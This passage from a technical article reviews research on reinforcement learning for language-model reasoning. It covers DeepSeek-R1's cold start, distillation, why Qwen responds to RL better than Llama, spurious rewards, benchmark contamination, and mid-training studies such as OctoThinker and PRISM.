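| Codeforces rating | 1,444 | 1,534 | 1,687 | 1,746 | 2,029 |
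| IF-Eval | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |

On AIME, Dev1 scored 19 points lower than R1-Zero but 43 points higher than V3-Base, which scored 15.6%. Training on a few thousand examples therefore produced about 70% of the gain that R1-Zero made over 10,400 steps of RL, though many of those examples were themselves products of that RL run.

Guo and colleagues attribute Dev1's weaker reasoning to the small cold-start dataset. The AIME results fit this explanation, since fine-tuning V3-Base on 800,000 examples gave 78.1%. The CNMO results fit it less well, because Dev3 still scored almost 11 points below R1-Zero despite the larger dataset.

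The explanation also doesn't account for the programming results, which improved immediately with the cold start. Dev1 beat R1-Zero by 7.5 points on LiveCodeBench and by 90 rating points on Codeforces. The LiveCodeBench gain came from the medium problems, where the success rate rose from 59% to 73%, and the hard ones, where it rose from 17% to 23%. R1-Zero already solved 98% of the easy problems, so formatting errors can't be the main reason for the gap. Dev1's training on examples from programming contests may have helped, or the R1-Zero scores may come from the earlier checkpoint. Dev1 scored lower than R1-Zero on SWE-bench Verified and Aider-Polyglot, two tests closer to everyday software work.

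Instruction following improved most clearly. The cold start alone raised the IF-Eval score by 25 points, and the RL stage that followed added only 0.3. The cold start also doubled the AlpacaEval score, partly because DeepSeek showed the judge only the final summary of each response. R1-Zero's summaries gave little more than the answer, whereas the cold-start examples taught Dev1 to write out a short solution.

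The final RL stage brought the largest gains on AlpacaEval. Guo and colleagues describe its effect on mathematics and code as marginal. This is true of AIME and LiveCodeBench, but the Codeforces rating rose by 283 points, more than at any earlier stage.

### Did the cold start improve R1's potential?

In the preprint, DeepSeek said cold-start data had two advantages over R1-Zero's approach, "readability" and "potential". "Potential" meant that a carefully designed pattern of reasoning had led to better performance. The January results were mostly consistent with that claim. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, compared with 71.0% for R1-Zero, and was far ahead in programming, though R1-Zero was already slightly better on GPQA.

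With the *Nature* figures, R1's lead on AIME shrinks to 1.9 points, about half a problem on a 30-problem test. The two models tie at 86.7% when each samples many answers and submits the most common one. R1-Zero beats the finished R1 by 9.3 points on CNMO and 4.3 on GPQA, and Guo and colleagues mark both of its scores as statistically significant. The CNMO result deserves some weight because the 2024 contest took place after V3-Base's training data cutoff, so the model is unlikely to have seen the problems.

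Comparing R1-Zero with the finished R1 is also a poor test of the cold start, because R1 had two further stages of training. Dev2 is a better match for R1-Zero, since both had a single RL stage. Dev2 scored 3.9 points lower than R1-Zero on AIME, 14.2 lower on CNMO and 5.1 lower on GPQA, but higher on both programming benchmarks. These results support the claim about potential in programming, but not in mathematics or science. By September DeepSeek was more cautious, acknowledging in the supplement that R1-Zero's raw reasoning "may possess potential that extends beyond the limitations of current human priors".

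Even so, R1-Zero and Dev2 differ in too many ways for their scores to isolate the effect of the cold start. In the last fifth of its training, R1-Zero could write responses twice as long as before, and its accuracy jumped when the limit was raised. Dev2 never had the higher limit. R1-Zero also trained for longer, taking 101,000 GPU-hours compared with 41,000 for all of R1's training, so Dev2 reached its scores with less than half the computation. This may mean that the cold start made RL faster, one of the possibilities that DeepSeek set out to test. But only a developer who already has a model like R1-Zero to write the examples can save computation this way.

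Dev2 was also trained with the language-consistency reward. *DeepSeek-R1 (Nature Version)* suggests that this reward weakened Dev2's mathematical performance. In DeepSeek's experiment with the 7-billion-parameter model, the reward left AIME accuracy about the same and slightly reduced programming performance. This is the opposite of Dev2's pattern, so the experiment gives little support to the suggestion. But Dev2 is almost a hundred times larger and could respond differently.

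These differences also weaken the opposite claim, that human patterns of reasoning limit what a model explores. Guo and colleagues skipped the supervised stage for R1-Zero because they suspected this, and in the supplement they present it as something the study demonstrates. Dev2's lower mathematics scores are compatible with it. However, they argue there that human-written answers often leave out reflection and checking, and DeepSeek had selected and rewritten its cold-start examples to include both. A proper test would apply the same RL, with the same problems, rewards, length limit and number of steps, to V3-Base and to Dev1, preferably several times each, but DeepSeek reports no such experiment.

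### Reinforcement learning compared with distillation

DeepSeek also compared two ways of training Qwen2.5-32B, a base model from Alibaba with 32 billion parameters. It trained one copy with more than 10,000 steps of RL on mathematics, programming and science problems, with no SFT beforehand. It trained another using only SFT on the 800,000 examples from R1's third stage. This second method is called distillation, which means training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs.

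| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-32B with RL | Qwen2.5-32B with distillation |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 47.0 | 72.6 |
| AIME 2024, most common of 64 answers | 60.0 | 83.3 |
| MATH-500 | 91.6 | 94.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | 55.0 | 62.1 |
| LiveCodeBench | 40.2 | 57.2 |

The distilled model scored higher on every benchmark. DeepSeek concluded in the preprint that RL on smaller models takes enormous computing power and may still fall short of distillation, but that going beyond the best existing models may require stronger base models and more RL. The second conclusion follows from how distillation works, because someone must first train a teacher that can solve the problems. Here the teacher was about 20 times the size of the student and had itself been trained with RL. The comparison leaves out the computation used to train the teacher, and a developer without access to one could not have used distillation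 to save computation.

The distilled model was trained on at least a hundred times as many examples as a cold start of a few thousand, and it had no RL afterwards. The result therefore doesn't directly test a cold start, though people sometimes take it as an argument for one. DeepSeek says that applying RL to its distilled models brought significant further gains, but it left exploring that step to other researchers.

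DeepSeek fine-tuned several other base models on the same 800,000 examples. V3-Base scored 78.1% on AIME (as Dev3), compared with 72.6% for Qwen2.5-32B, 50.4% for Llama 3.1 8B and 28.9% for the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math. The value of a set of worked examples therefore depends heavily on the base model trained on them.

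## Why does reinforcement learning from the base model work on some models and stall on others?

Most researchers who copied DeepSeek's R1-Zero recipe in early 2025 used Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, which responded well to RL without a cold start. The same training often did little for Meta's Llama models. The difference comes partly from the text each developer used for pre-training and partly from how researchers measured the gains.

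### Four behaviours in a number puzzle

*Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) compares two base models of similar size, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers with the four arithmetic operations to reach a target. With 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Gandhi and colleagues trained both models with PPO for 250 steps, sampling four rollouts per puzzle. At around step 30, Qwen's responses became much longer and more accurate. Qwen finished at about 60% accuracy and Llama at about 30%.

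Both models started with similarly low scores, so the success rate before RL can't explain the gap. Gandhi and colleagues looked at how the models wrote, using GPT-4o-mini to count four behaviours:

- verification: checking a result against what the problem requires
- backtracking: abandoning an approach that has failed
- subgoal setting: breaking the problem into steps
- backward chaining: working back from the target to the given numbers

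Before RL, Qwen showed all four behaviors more often than Llama. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model showed them more often than the small one, but it still rarely backtracked.

To test whether the behaviours caused the improvement, Gandhi and colleagues added a step before RL that they call priming, in which they fine-tuned the models on Countdown solutions by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Five sets of solutions contained different combinations of the behaviours, all including backtracking. After priming with these sets, RL brought Llama up to Qwen's level or beyond. Of two control sets, one had empty chains of thought and the other had placeholder tokens matching the length of real reasoning. Llama stayed at 30 to 35% with both controls, so longer responses alone did not help.

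Another set showed the right behaviours but contained only wrong solutions. Llama primed on this set did as well after RL as when primed on correct solutions. The priming apparently taught the model to try a combination, compare it with the target and try another, and RL could then reward the attempts that succeeded. Countdown suits this method because checking a candidate takes only simple arithmetic. Backtracking would presumably help less on a problem that depends on knowing a particular theorem, and Gandhi and colleagues expect the useful behaviours to vary with the task. Even in Countdown, when the priming data included all four behaviours, RL increased backtracking and verification but reduced the other two.

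Gandhi and colleagues then tried to produce the same effect with more general text. Backtracking and verification were uncommon in a sample of 200,000 documents from two mathematical web collections. They selected documents with these behaviours from one collection, along with a control set that mostly lacked them, and had Qwen2.5-32B rewrite both sets as questions, thoughts and answers. Llama-3.2-3B trained on the first set matched Qwen after RL, while the control model improved only a little. Because Qwen2.5-32B rewrote both sets, imitation of its style can't explain the difference. Each set had just 8.3 million tokens, about 0.03% of the mid-training run in *PRISM*.

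### Ten base models with one recipe

However, Llama does not always stall. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) applied GRPO to ten base models, with the same training settings and about 8,000 mathematics problems for each. All ten improved. The table gives the accuracy of eight of them before and after RL, in per cent. The average covers six mathematics benchmarks.

| Base model | Average | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
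|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 5.3 → 18.6 | 21.2 → 75.0 | 4.2 → 15.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.6 → 22.0 | 39.7 → 79.2 | 13.6 → 23.0 |
| DeepSeek-Math 7B | 11.3 → 29.2 | 28.4 → 78.5 | 19.4 → 39.6 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 27.6 → 49.6 | 78.6 → 92.0 | 43.6 → 70.6 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 12.1 → 20.9 | 36.7 → 49.5 | 15.8 → 34.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 40.3 → 55.2 | 88.2 → 91.7 | 64.6 → 78.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 37.2 → 59.5 | 65.5 → 90.2 | 63.6 → 80.2 |
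| Qwen2.5 32B | 45.9 → 61.9 | 92.9 → 95.9 | 68.6 → 82.4 |

Mistral Small and Qwen2.5-Math 7B both gained about 22 points, so a large gain doesn't require a Qwen model. Llama's average overstates its gain, because more than half of it came from GSM8K, the easiest of the six tests. Llama ended up scoring about the same as a Qwen model one-sixteenth its size.

To get these results, Zeng and colleagues had to adapt the prompts and problems to the weaker models. They gave Llama and Mistral 7B simpler prompts and dropped the usual format reward. When they instead gave a reward of −1 to any response that failed to put its answer in a box, Llama's responses grew longer, its accuracy did not improve, and training collapsed. Mistral 7B collapsed similarly when trained on the harder MATH problems, where it found too few correct answers, as the mixed-group calculation predicts. Qwen2.5 7B did worse when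 trained on easier problems, so the best training set for one model can be a poor choice for another. Some of the reported failures on Llama may therefore have come from prompts and problems chosen for Qwen.

Zeng and colleagues also used GPT-4o to count reasoning behaviours, in nearly the same categories as Gandhi and colleagues. Qwen2.5 7B and 32B already showed these behaviours often and changed little during RL. In Mistral Small, verification and backtracking rose from almost 0% of responses to about 50%, and in Llama 3.1 8B, verification and trying out cases one by one rose three- to fourfold. So these behaviours can spread without priming. This doesn't directly contradict the Countdown result, because Zeng and colleagues used a larger Llama and different problems. The increase also fits the Price equation, in which a trait can grow quickly from a very low rate but not from zero. Mistral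 Small's pass@k rose too, by 13 to 30 points for *k* up to 128, which Zeng and colleagues cite as evidence that RL did more than rerank answers the model already gave.

### How prompts can hide what a base model can do

A base model may fail a test because it continues the question instead of answering it. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, gave 500 MATH questions to six base models with different prompt templates. Llama and the DeepSeek models answered more often when the prompt used R1-Zero's template. The Qwen2.5 models did best with the bare question, which they answered every time. For the two Qwen2.5-Math models, the choice of prompt changed MATH-500 accuracy enormously:

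| Prompt | Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math 7B |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero's template | 21.2 | 0.0 |
| Qwen's own chat template | 33.0 | 50.6 |
| Four worked examples, then the question | 50.4 | 61.6 |
| The question alone | 61.8 | 69.0 |

Liu and colleagues suspect that Qwen's developers joined questions and answers into single documents for pre-training, since the Qwen2.5-Math data included material from chat models. If so, these models had already received something close to SFT. An unsuitable template also lowers a model's score before RL, which makes the gain from RL look larger. When Liu and colleagues trained the 1.5B model with each template, the starting scores differed widely, but with suitable problems every version ended at about 40% on average across five benchmarks. Before RL, the model had scored 33.1% on the same benchmarks when given only the questions, without a template.

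The template also affected which problems were useful for training. With R1-Zero's template, training on a narrow set of problems gave the 1.5B model a lower final score. With Qwen's template, training on GSM8K alone gave the best result and nearly doubled accuracy on the harder tests. GSM8K's school word problems are unlikely to have taught the model competition mathematics, so Liu and colleagues conclude that RL was reinforcing reasoning behaviours the model already had.

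Liu and colleagues also prompted DeepSeek-V3-Base with R1-Zero's template and found that it already wrote "Aha!" and "Wait, I'm overthinking" before any RL. R1-Zero's "aha moment" was thus an existing behavior that became more frequent after RL. They also found that reflection did not necessarily come with higher accuracy.

Growing response length is also ambiguous evidence. Standard GRPO divides each response's contribution by its length, so each token in a long wrong answer receives a smaller penalty than a token in a short one. Training can then favour longer wrong answers. Liu and colleagues' variant, Dr. GRPO, removes both this division and the division by the standard deviation of the rewards. Incorrect responses became much shorter, with no loss of accuracy.

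Prompts and algorithms explain only part of the difference between models. Even with Dr. GRPO and R1-Zero's template, Llama-3.2-3B gained very little from RL. RL improved it far more after continued pre-training on mathematical web text, whether or not it was then also trained on concatenated question-answer pairs. Later studies of mid-training developed this approach on a much larger scale.

### Is any base model unprepared?

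Liu and colleagues found that all six of their base models could solve some of the problems within eight attempts, so RL had correct answers to reward. This is unsurprising because the web contains textbooks, homework forums and worked solutions. Newer web text also contains answers from other language models. In the supplement to its *Nature* paper, DeepSeek says that some of the web pages used to train V3-Base contained many answers generated by OpenAI models, and that V3-Base may have learned from them indirectly, but that it did not deliberately add such text in the last phase of pre-training. Zeng and colleagues attribute Qwen2.5's early reflective behaviour to its developers' extensive use of synthetic data.

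As with Olmo 3, a model that skips SFT may still have trained on worked reasoning before RL. A better comparison between base models would measure how often each one reasons usefully before RL, as Gandhi and colleagues did, and how it scores with its best prompt.

### How random rewards improved Qwen

If RL mostly strengthens existing habits, a faulty reward might sometimes be enough to improve a model. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Spurious Rewards* by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards that contained less and less information about the right answer. Before this training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500.

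| Reward given for | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| A correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing: a coin toss for each response | 21.4 |
| Any answer placed in a box | 13.8 |

Llama and OLMo 2 models gained little from the random and incorrect rewards, and some got worse. Shao and colleagues traced much of the difference to what they call code reasoning. In 65% of its responses, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote a Python program and then made up the program's output, since it could not run code. These responses were right 61% of the time, compared with 28% for the rest. Training with random rewards raised the share of responses with code to more than 90%. Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its accuracy by 15 points without any training. The same opening cut the accuracy of the general-purpose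 Qwen2.5-7B by 19 points, because that model solved problems less accurately with code than without it.

Random rewards can strengthen a model's existing tendencies because of GRPO's clipping rule. The advantages average out to zero when rewards are random, but clipping affects common and rare tokens differently. The limits on the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one are typically 0.8 and 1.2. Above the upper limit, a positive advantage has no effect, but a negative one still lowers the probability. Below the lower limit, only a positive advantage has an effect. Random rewards therefore tend to move the probability back toward its old value once the ratio passes either limit. For a token with an old probability of 0.5, this happens above 0.6 and below 0.4. A token that started at 0.85 would have to pass 1.02 before clipping lowered it, but a probability can't exceed 1. The same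 is true of any token that starts above about 0.83, so on average clipping can only raise its probability.

When Shao and colleagues disabled clipping, random rewards no longer reliably improved performance, although some runs still improved by chance. In the first version of their paper, from June 2025, they left the exact mechanism to future work. In the February 2026 revision, they made the bias from clipping their main explanation and presented code reasoning as a case study of a habit it can amplify.

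### Memorised answers and weak baselines

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, proposed that random rewards were bringing out memorised test answers. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B only the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. The model reproduced the missing text exactly in 54.6% of cases and answered 53.6% of the problems correctly. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a test released in May 2025, after the Qwen model came out, Qwen reproduced the missing text for none of the problems and answered 2% correctly. This is strong evidence that Qwen's training data included MATH-500 problems, probably with their solutions.

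Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems with 5 or 10 steps. Correct rewards, which gave partial credit for close answers, steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B until its average reward exceeded the best of 16 attempts by the starting model. Random rewards gave no reliable improvement, and rewarding errors quickly ruined the model. Wu and colleagues conclude that contamination, not Qwen's general mathematical ability, caused the gains on MATH-500. The experiment can't fully separate the two, because the new problems are long decimal calculations, which differ from competition problems in more than their novelty. For example, a habit of writing programs without running them may help with competition problems but not with long calculations.

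Results from Shao and colleagues also suggest that contamination plays some role. On the 2024 AIME, incorrect and random rewards each raised accuracy by about 10 points, compared with 15 for correct rewards. On the 2025 exam, whose questions postdate the models' knowledge cutoff, the weak and spurious rewards changed accuracy by between −0.4 and 4.5 points, and correct rewards did clearly better. However, Qwen2.5-Math-7B still solved familiar problems when the researchers changed the numbers, which it could not have done by recalling stored answers.

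Later papers disagree about contamination. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) searches the network for layers that switch the model from reasoning to recall. It treats a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before RL and right afterwards, but this rule would also include problems the model newly solved by reasoning. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that its own training data was free of contamination because none of its datasets appears among the listed sources for Qwen2.5-Math. This argument covers only the problems used for RL, whereas Wu and colleagues found contamination in the test. According to the same paper, clipped updates with random rewards mainly change the model's entropy, a measure of how spread out its token probabilities are.

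A simpler objection is that the reported starting score may understate what the model can already do. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a method said to improve reasoning should at least beat prompting with a few worked examples, which requires no training. Training with random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 49.4% to about 71% on MATH-500, but Liu and colleagues had measured 69.0% for the same model with no further training and no template. The two test set-ups differ somewhat, but the comparison suggests that random rewards mostly recovered accuracy that the prompt had suppressed. Correct rewards raised the score further, to 78.5%. A claimed RL gain on Qwen2.5 therefore needs support from a fresh test, a comparison with the starting model under a good prompt, and preferably results from a second model family.

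### A scaling law from chess

Comparisons between Qwen and Llama can't show how much pre-training a model needs before RL, because the two families differ in almost everything. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) controlled every stage of training in a smaller system. They pre-trained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human chess games from Lichess. The data contained only moves, so the models saw no examples of explicit reasoning during pre-training. The team then used SFT to teach the models to write out several possible continuations before choosing a move, and applied GRPO to chess puzzles. A model earned a reward of 1 only if it played every move of the solution correctly. Because all the RL runs followed SFT, the study measures the effect of pre-training on RL but does not test RL straight from a base model.

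The RL experiments used four model sizes, from 20 million to 680 million parameters, and 36 combinations of pre-training and RL. Shen and colleagues fitted the results on puzzles of intermediate difficulty with

R = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C₀)

Here R is pass@1 after RL, L is the pre-training loss on games held out from training, N is the number of parameters, T is the number of pre-training tokens, and C is the computation spent on RL. C₀ is a fixed reference amount, 10²⁰ arithmetic operations. When C equals C₀, the second term is zero, so f(L) is the predicted score. The function g is the number of points that each tenfold increase in RL computation adds.

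Models with a lower pre-training loss scored higher after RL. The rank correlation between loss and score had a magnitude of 0.93 at 10¹⁶ operations of RL and 0.99 at 10²⁰. Pre-training loss predicted these scores better than it predicted the scores just after SFT, so RL did not erase the differences between starting models. Models with more pre-training scored higher at the reference point and also gained more from each further increase in RL. This gain rose roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of pre-training tokens, with a correlation of 0.84, and was slightly greater in larger models for a given number of tokens.

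When the compute budget was small, Shen and colleagues found it best to use nearly all of it for pre-training, because extra RL did not make up for a weak start. As the budget grew, the best share for RL rose from 5% to 32% for the 20-million-parameter model. When they used the fitted formula to search over many budgets and model sizes, the best share rose from about 20% at 50 million parameters to 28% at 680 million. These figures are for pass@1. At pass@16, RL barely helped the larger models and sometimes hurt them, and more pre-training was often the better use of compute.

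The percentages may not carry over to language models, whose data and rollouts are very different. The formula also applies only while scores are rising steadily. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so each tenfold increase in RL can't keep adding the same number of points, and the slopes flattened on easy puzzles.

Shen and colleagues tested whether the pattern holds for text by pre-training a 1-billion-parameter language model on up to 200 billion tokens, mostly mathematical. They took 14 checkpoints between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens and gave each the same SFT and RL on mathematics problems. Lower pre-training loss again predicted a higher score after RL, and the slope again rose almost linearly with the logarithm of the token count.

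This check used one model size and one mix of text, so it measured the effect of the amount of pre-training but not of its content. The loss is an average over all tokens, so it may barely reflect a rare but useful behaviour. Gandhi and colleagues trained two copies of Llama on the same amount of mathematical text in the same format, and only the copy whose text contained backtracking and verification went on to match Qwen.

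## What kind of mid-training makes a base model respond to reinforcement learning?

Gandhi and colleagues got Llama-3.2-3B to learn a number puzzle through RL after training it on only 8.3 million tokens of text with backtracking and verification. Competition mathematics took far more preparation. Wang and colleagues mid-trained the same Llama model on about 220 billion tokens, and the resulting models, called OctoThinker, roughly matched Qwen2.5-3B in mathematics after RL. Their experiments and the larger PRISM study that followed showed that some kinds of text prepare a model for RL much better than others, and that a model's scores before RL are a poor predictor of which kinds work best.

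### How Llama fails without mid-training

Wang and colleagues first applied GRPO to both base models on about 8,000 mathematics problems, with 16 rollouts per problem and a limit of 4,096 tokens per response. Qwen's correct responses grew steadily longer, and its scores improved on both easy and hard tests. Llama typically gave a boxed answer first and then repeated itself until it reached the token limit. Its scores barely rose, and they fell on GSM8K.

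Reasoning can't improve an answer the model has already given, so mid-training was meant to make the model reason before answering often enough for RL to reward that behavior.

### Changing one ingredient at a time

Wang and colleagues mid-trained copies of Llama-3.2-3B on 20 billion tokens each and then applied the same RL to each copy. Before RL, copies trained on the mathematical web-page collections FineMath-4plus and MegaMath-Web-Pro scored almost the same. After RL, the MegaMath copy had improved substantially and the FineMath copy only marginally. The FineMath copy still began its responses with a boxed answer and then repeated the word "Solution" until it reached the length limit.

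Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the quality of the text. Part of that quality may come from cleaning by a larger language model, and a small model may learn more from the cleaned text than from the original web pages. For a larger collection, MegaMath-Web-Pro-Max, they had Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct clean up the pages, using a prompt modelled on the one used for MegaMath-Web-Pro.

They next replaced a tenth of the web text with questions and answers. Answers with short solutions brought no improvement over web text alone. Answers with long chains of thought, some with reflection and backtracking, brought large gains after RL but made training unstable, with responses suddenly lengthening and scores dropping. The long-chain models were also allowed longer responses, up to 8,192 tokens, so the data may not explain the whole difference.

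Adding 1% of instruction data, mostly conversations between users and chatbots, made the short solutions useful. After about 200 steps of RL, the model trained with instruction data overtook the one trained without it, and its responses lengthened more smoothly. With long chains of thought, the instruction data helped for a while but did not prevent the eventual decline.

Two changes to the RL stage helped more. Prompting the model to think before answering made response length grow gradually, though scores still fell late in training. Wang and colleagues then raised the response limit in stages, from 2,048 tokens to 4,096 at step 200 and 8,192 at step 320. With this schedule, scores kept improving until the run ended at step 400. Some of the instability therefore came from the RL settings, and researchers who used a fixed limit could have wrongly attributed it to the long chains.

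Finally, they tested the effect of the amount of mid-training by comparing checkpoints at 20, 70 and 100 billion tokens from one run. The last two had similar scores before RL, but the 100-billion-token checkpoint was ahead after RL, so the extra training had helped in a way that the scores before RL did not show.

### The full OctoThinker recipe

For the final models, Wang and colleagues trained on 200 billion tokens at a constant learning rate. Nearly three-quarters of this text came from MegaMath-Web-Pro-Max. They then made three copies and trained each on another 20 billion tokens while lowering the learning rate. Questions and answers made up 30% of each copy's new data, with long chains of thought in one copy, short solutions in another and both in the third.

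They chose 30% because the benefit levelled off beyond that share in shorter trials. The trials also showed that question sets derived from sources such as GSM8K and MATH helped RL more than questions extracted from web documents. GSM8K and MATH-500 were among the tests, so some of this advantage may come from practice on similar problems.

The 3-billion-parameter models had these scores before RL, in per cent:

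| Version of Llama-3.2-3B | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Original base model | 30.5 | 7.4 |
| After 200 billion tokens | 56.0 | 22.4 |
| Then long chains of thought | 56.1 | 25.8 |
| Then short solutions | 63.3 | 31.4 |
| Then both | 64.4 | 30.8 |

RL reversed the order, with the long-chain model finishing slightly ahead of the other two and matching Qwen2.5-3B. A developer who chose the model with the highest MATH-500 score before RL would have discarded the long-chain model. At 1 billion parameters, however, the long-chain model finished slightly behind, so the best data may depend on model size. Wang and colleagues also mid-trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama but reported RL results only for the two smaller sizes.

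The recipe depends on existing reasoning models because one of its long-chain datasets consists of DeepSeek outputs. Wang and colleagues list removing this dependence as future work.

### PRISM's test on seven models

Runwal and colleagues mid-trained seven base models from the Granite, Llama, Mistral and Nemotron-H families, ranging from 3 billion to 24 billion parameters. They used one recipe for all seven, training each on about 27 billion tokens of web pages, code, chat data and worked reasoning in mathematics, programming and science. Every model improved sharply in mathematics and programming. The MATH-500 score of Mistral Small, the largest, rose from 26.9% to 80.8%.

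For three of the models, they also varied the subjects in mid-training and in RL. The table below gives GPQA Diamond scores and an overall average that weights mathematics, programming and GPQA equally. M stands for mathematics, C for code and S for science.

| Mid-training | RL | Llama 3.1 8B, average | Llama, GPQA | Granite 3.3 8B, average | Granite, GPQA | Mistral 7B, average | Mistral, GPQA |
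|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 7.49 | 20.20 | 11.19 | 22.56 | 9.20 | 26.94 |
| M, C | None | 21.33 | 19.53 | 24.91 | 19.02 | 18.49 | 15.99 |
| M, C, S | None | 21.07 | 21.04 | 29.48 | 29.12 | 25.05 | 24.07 |
| M, C | M, C | 25.90 | 23.06 | 36.16 | 35.52 | 31.48 | 29.12 |
| M, C | M, C, S | 26.38 | 24.75 | 35.95 | 35.69 | 30.77 | 28.28 |
| M, C, S | M, C | 28.76 | 34.01 | 41.76 | 52.86 | 35.05 | 40.91 |
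| M, C, S | M, C, S | 29.69 | 36.03 | 40.16 | 51.52 | 35.14 | 41.75 |

Granite's average rose from 11.19 to 29.48 after mid-training on all three subjects, and then to 41.76 after RL. In all three models, mid-training contributed more to the gain than RL did.

Including science in Granite's mid-training raised its GPQA score after RL from 35.52% to 52.86%, even though the RL problems covered only mathematics and code. Adding science to the RL problems changed every model's average score by less than two points. Runwal and colleagues conclude that the choice of subjects matters most during mid-training. Their evidence is mainly about science, because the science data barely changed Granite's mathematics and programming scores after RL.

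The science data raised Llama's GPQA score by only 1.5 points after mid-training, but by 11 points after RL on mathematics and code. As with OctoThinker, testing the model only before RL would have greatly underestimated the value of the data.

PRISM recommends about 15 to 27 billion tokens of mid-training, based on a test with a 3-billion-parameter Granite model. The model's mathematics average rose from 26.3% to 40.2% after 10 billion tokens, but only to 42.4% after 31 billion. PRISM measured these scores before RL, and OctoThinker's gains from extra tokens did not appear at that stage, so the test may have missed a benefit from longer mid-training.

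### Did mid-training make RL work?

Runwal and colleagues also applied RL to four of the base models without mid-training, and concluded that mid-training is essential. Llama and Mistral 7B stayed near zero on AIME, and their GPQA scores fell. Granite improved on MATH-500, programming and science, but it finished below its mid-trained version by about 37 points in mathematics, 14 in programming and 5 in science. Nemotron-H did make moderate progress on AIME.

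The choice of RL problems put the base models at a disadvantage. Runwal and colleagues selected mathematics problems that the mid-trained Granite model solved exactly once in 16 attempts. A much weaker base model would produce very few mixed groups on these problems. Zeng and colleagues had already improved the base version of Llama 3.1 8B by giving it simpler prompts and easier problems. A fairer comparison would use problems suited to each starting model. Runwal and colleagues acknowledge that this would probably improve individual results.

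The low base scores also make mid-training look more effective than it was. Runwal and colleagues measured 6.5% on MATH-500 for Llama 3.1 8B, whereas Wang and colleagues measured 20.8% for the same model with four worked examples in the prompt. Mid-training raised the score to 73.5%, so a better prompt might account for about a fifth of that gain, but the rest is still large.

The prompt mattered far more for Nemotron-H. In PRISM's main results, mid-training raised the model's MATH-500 score from 49.5% to 76.6%. In a separate test on 200 of these problems, with a prompt to reason step by step, the base model scored 66.6% and the mid-trained model 61.6%. RL then raised the mid-trained model's score to 83.0%. The base model's GPQA score of 4.2% in the main results also suggests a formatting problem, since random guessing on this four-option test would score about 25%.

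Another difficulty is that the mid-training data include reasoning from stronger models. One source is OpenThoughts3, and *Front-Loading Reasoning* (Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues, 2025) describes data from the same project as long chains of thought by strong teacher models. After mid-training, Granite's median response to a MATH-500 problem grew from 120 tokens to 2,254. Some of PRISM's benefit therefore comes from distillation. Testing whether mid-training offers more than a cold start would require giving another copy of the base model the same reasoning data through SFT and then applying the same RL.

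The pipeline table also reports each run's best checkpoint, chosen by test score. This selection makes the RL results look somewhat better than a developer should expect on new problems, but it is unlikely to explain gains as large as Granite's.

Granite's science results suggest that mid-training can even do harm. Without mid-training, Granite scored roughly 47% on GPQA after RL on all three subjects, within about 5 points of the full pipeline's 51.5%. The copy mid-trained on mathematics and code reached 35.7% after RL on the same mix. Narrow mid-training may therefore have lowered Granite's science score by about 11 points.

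### How much each stage changed the weights

Runwal and colleagues measured how far training moved a model's weights with

δ = ‖W_new − W_old‖ / ‖W_old‖

where the double bars denote the overall size of a set of numbers. For Granite, δ was 0.175 for mid-training and 0.0003 for RL, a ratio of about 580. Mid-training changed about 91% of the weights by more than 1%, while RL changed only about 4% by that much. RL also left the model's internal representations almost unchanged, with a similarity above 0.998 on a scale where 1 means identical geometry.

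When Runwal and colleagues applied RL to the base version of Granite, δ was 0.0004, and the changes fell on the same parts of the network in similar proportions. They describe RL's weight changes as identical whatever the starting point, and suggest that mid-training moves the weights to where these changes can help.

However, two changes can be the same size and still point in different directions. In PRISM, mid-training with and without science data moved Granite's weights almost equally far (0.175 and 0.177), but the two changes had a cosine similarity of only 0.52, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. After RL, the resulting models differed by 17 points on GPQA. Two RL runs with the same settings would also be expected to produce changes of similar size. The weight measurements fit the proposed explanation, but they would also fit one in which RL learned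 different things from the two starting points.

### The loss of long-context ability

PRISM's mid-training used sequences of about 8,000 tokens, and this damaged Granite's ability to use longer inputs. On RULER, a test of finding information in long texts, the base model scored 59.1% at 128,000 tokens. After mid-training on mathematics and code, it scored 6.5% at that length but still scored 89.0% at 8,000 tokens.

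Runwal and colleagues repaired much of the damage with 1,000 more steps of training on long sequences, which raised the 128,000-token score to 38.4%. The score reached 42.2% when they first averaged the weights, with 15% from the base model and 85% from the mid-trained one. The repair also raised the programming average from 10.7 to 25.5, probably because the new data included long chains of thought about code. The GPQA score fell from 19.0% to 15.8%.

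The order of the stages can therefore affect both reasoning and memory for long inputs. On a smaller Granite model, mid-training worked best after the developer had extended the model's context window, although that checkpoint may have been a stronger starting point.

### Learning from the model's own solutions

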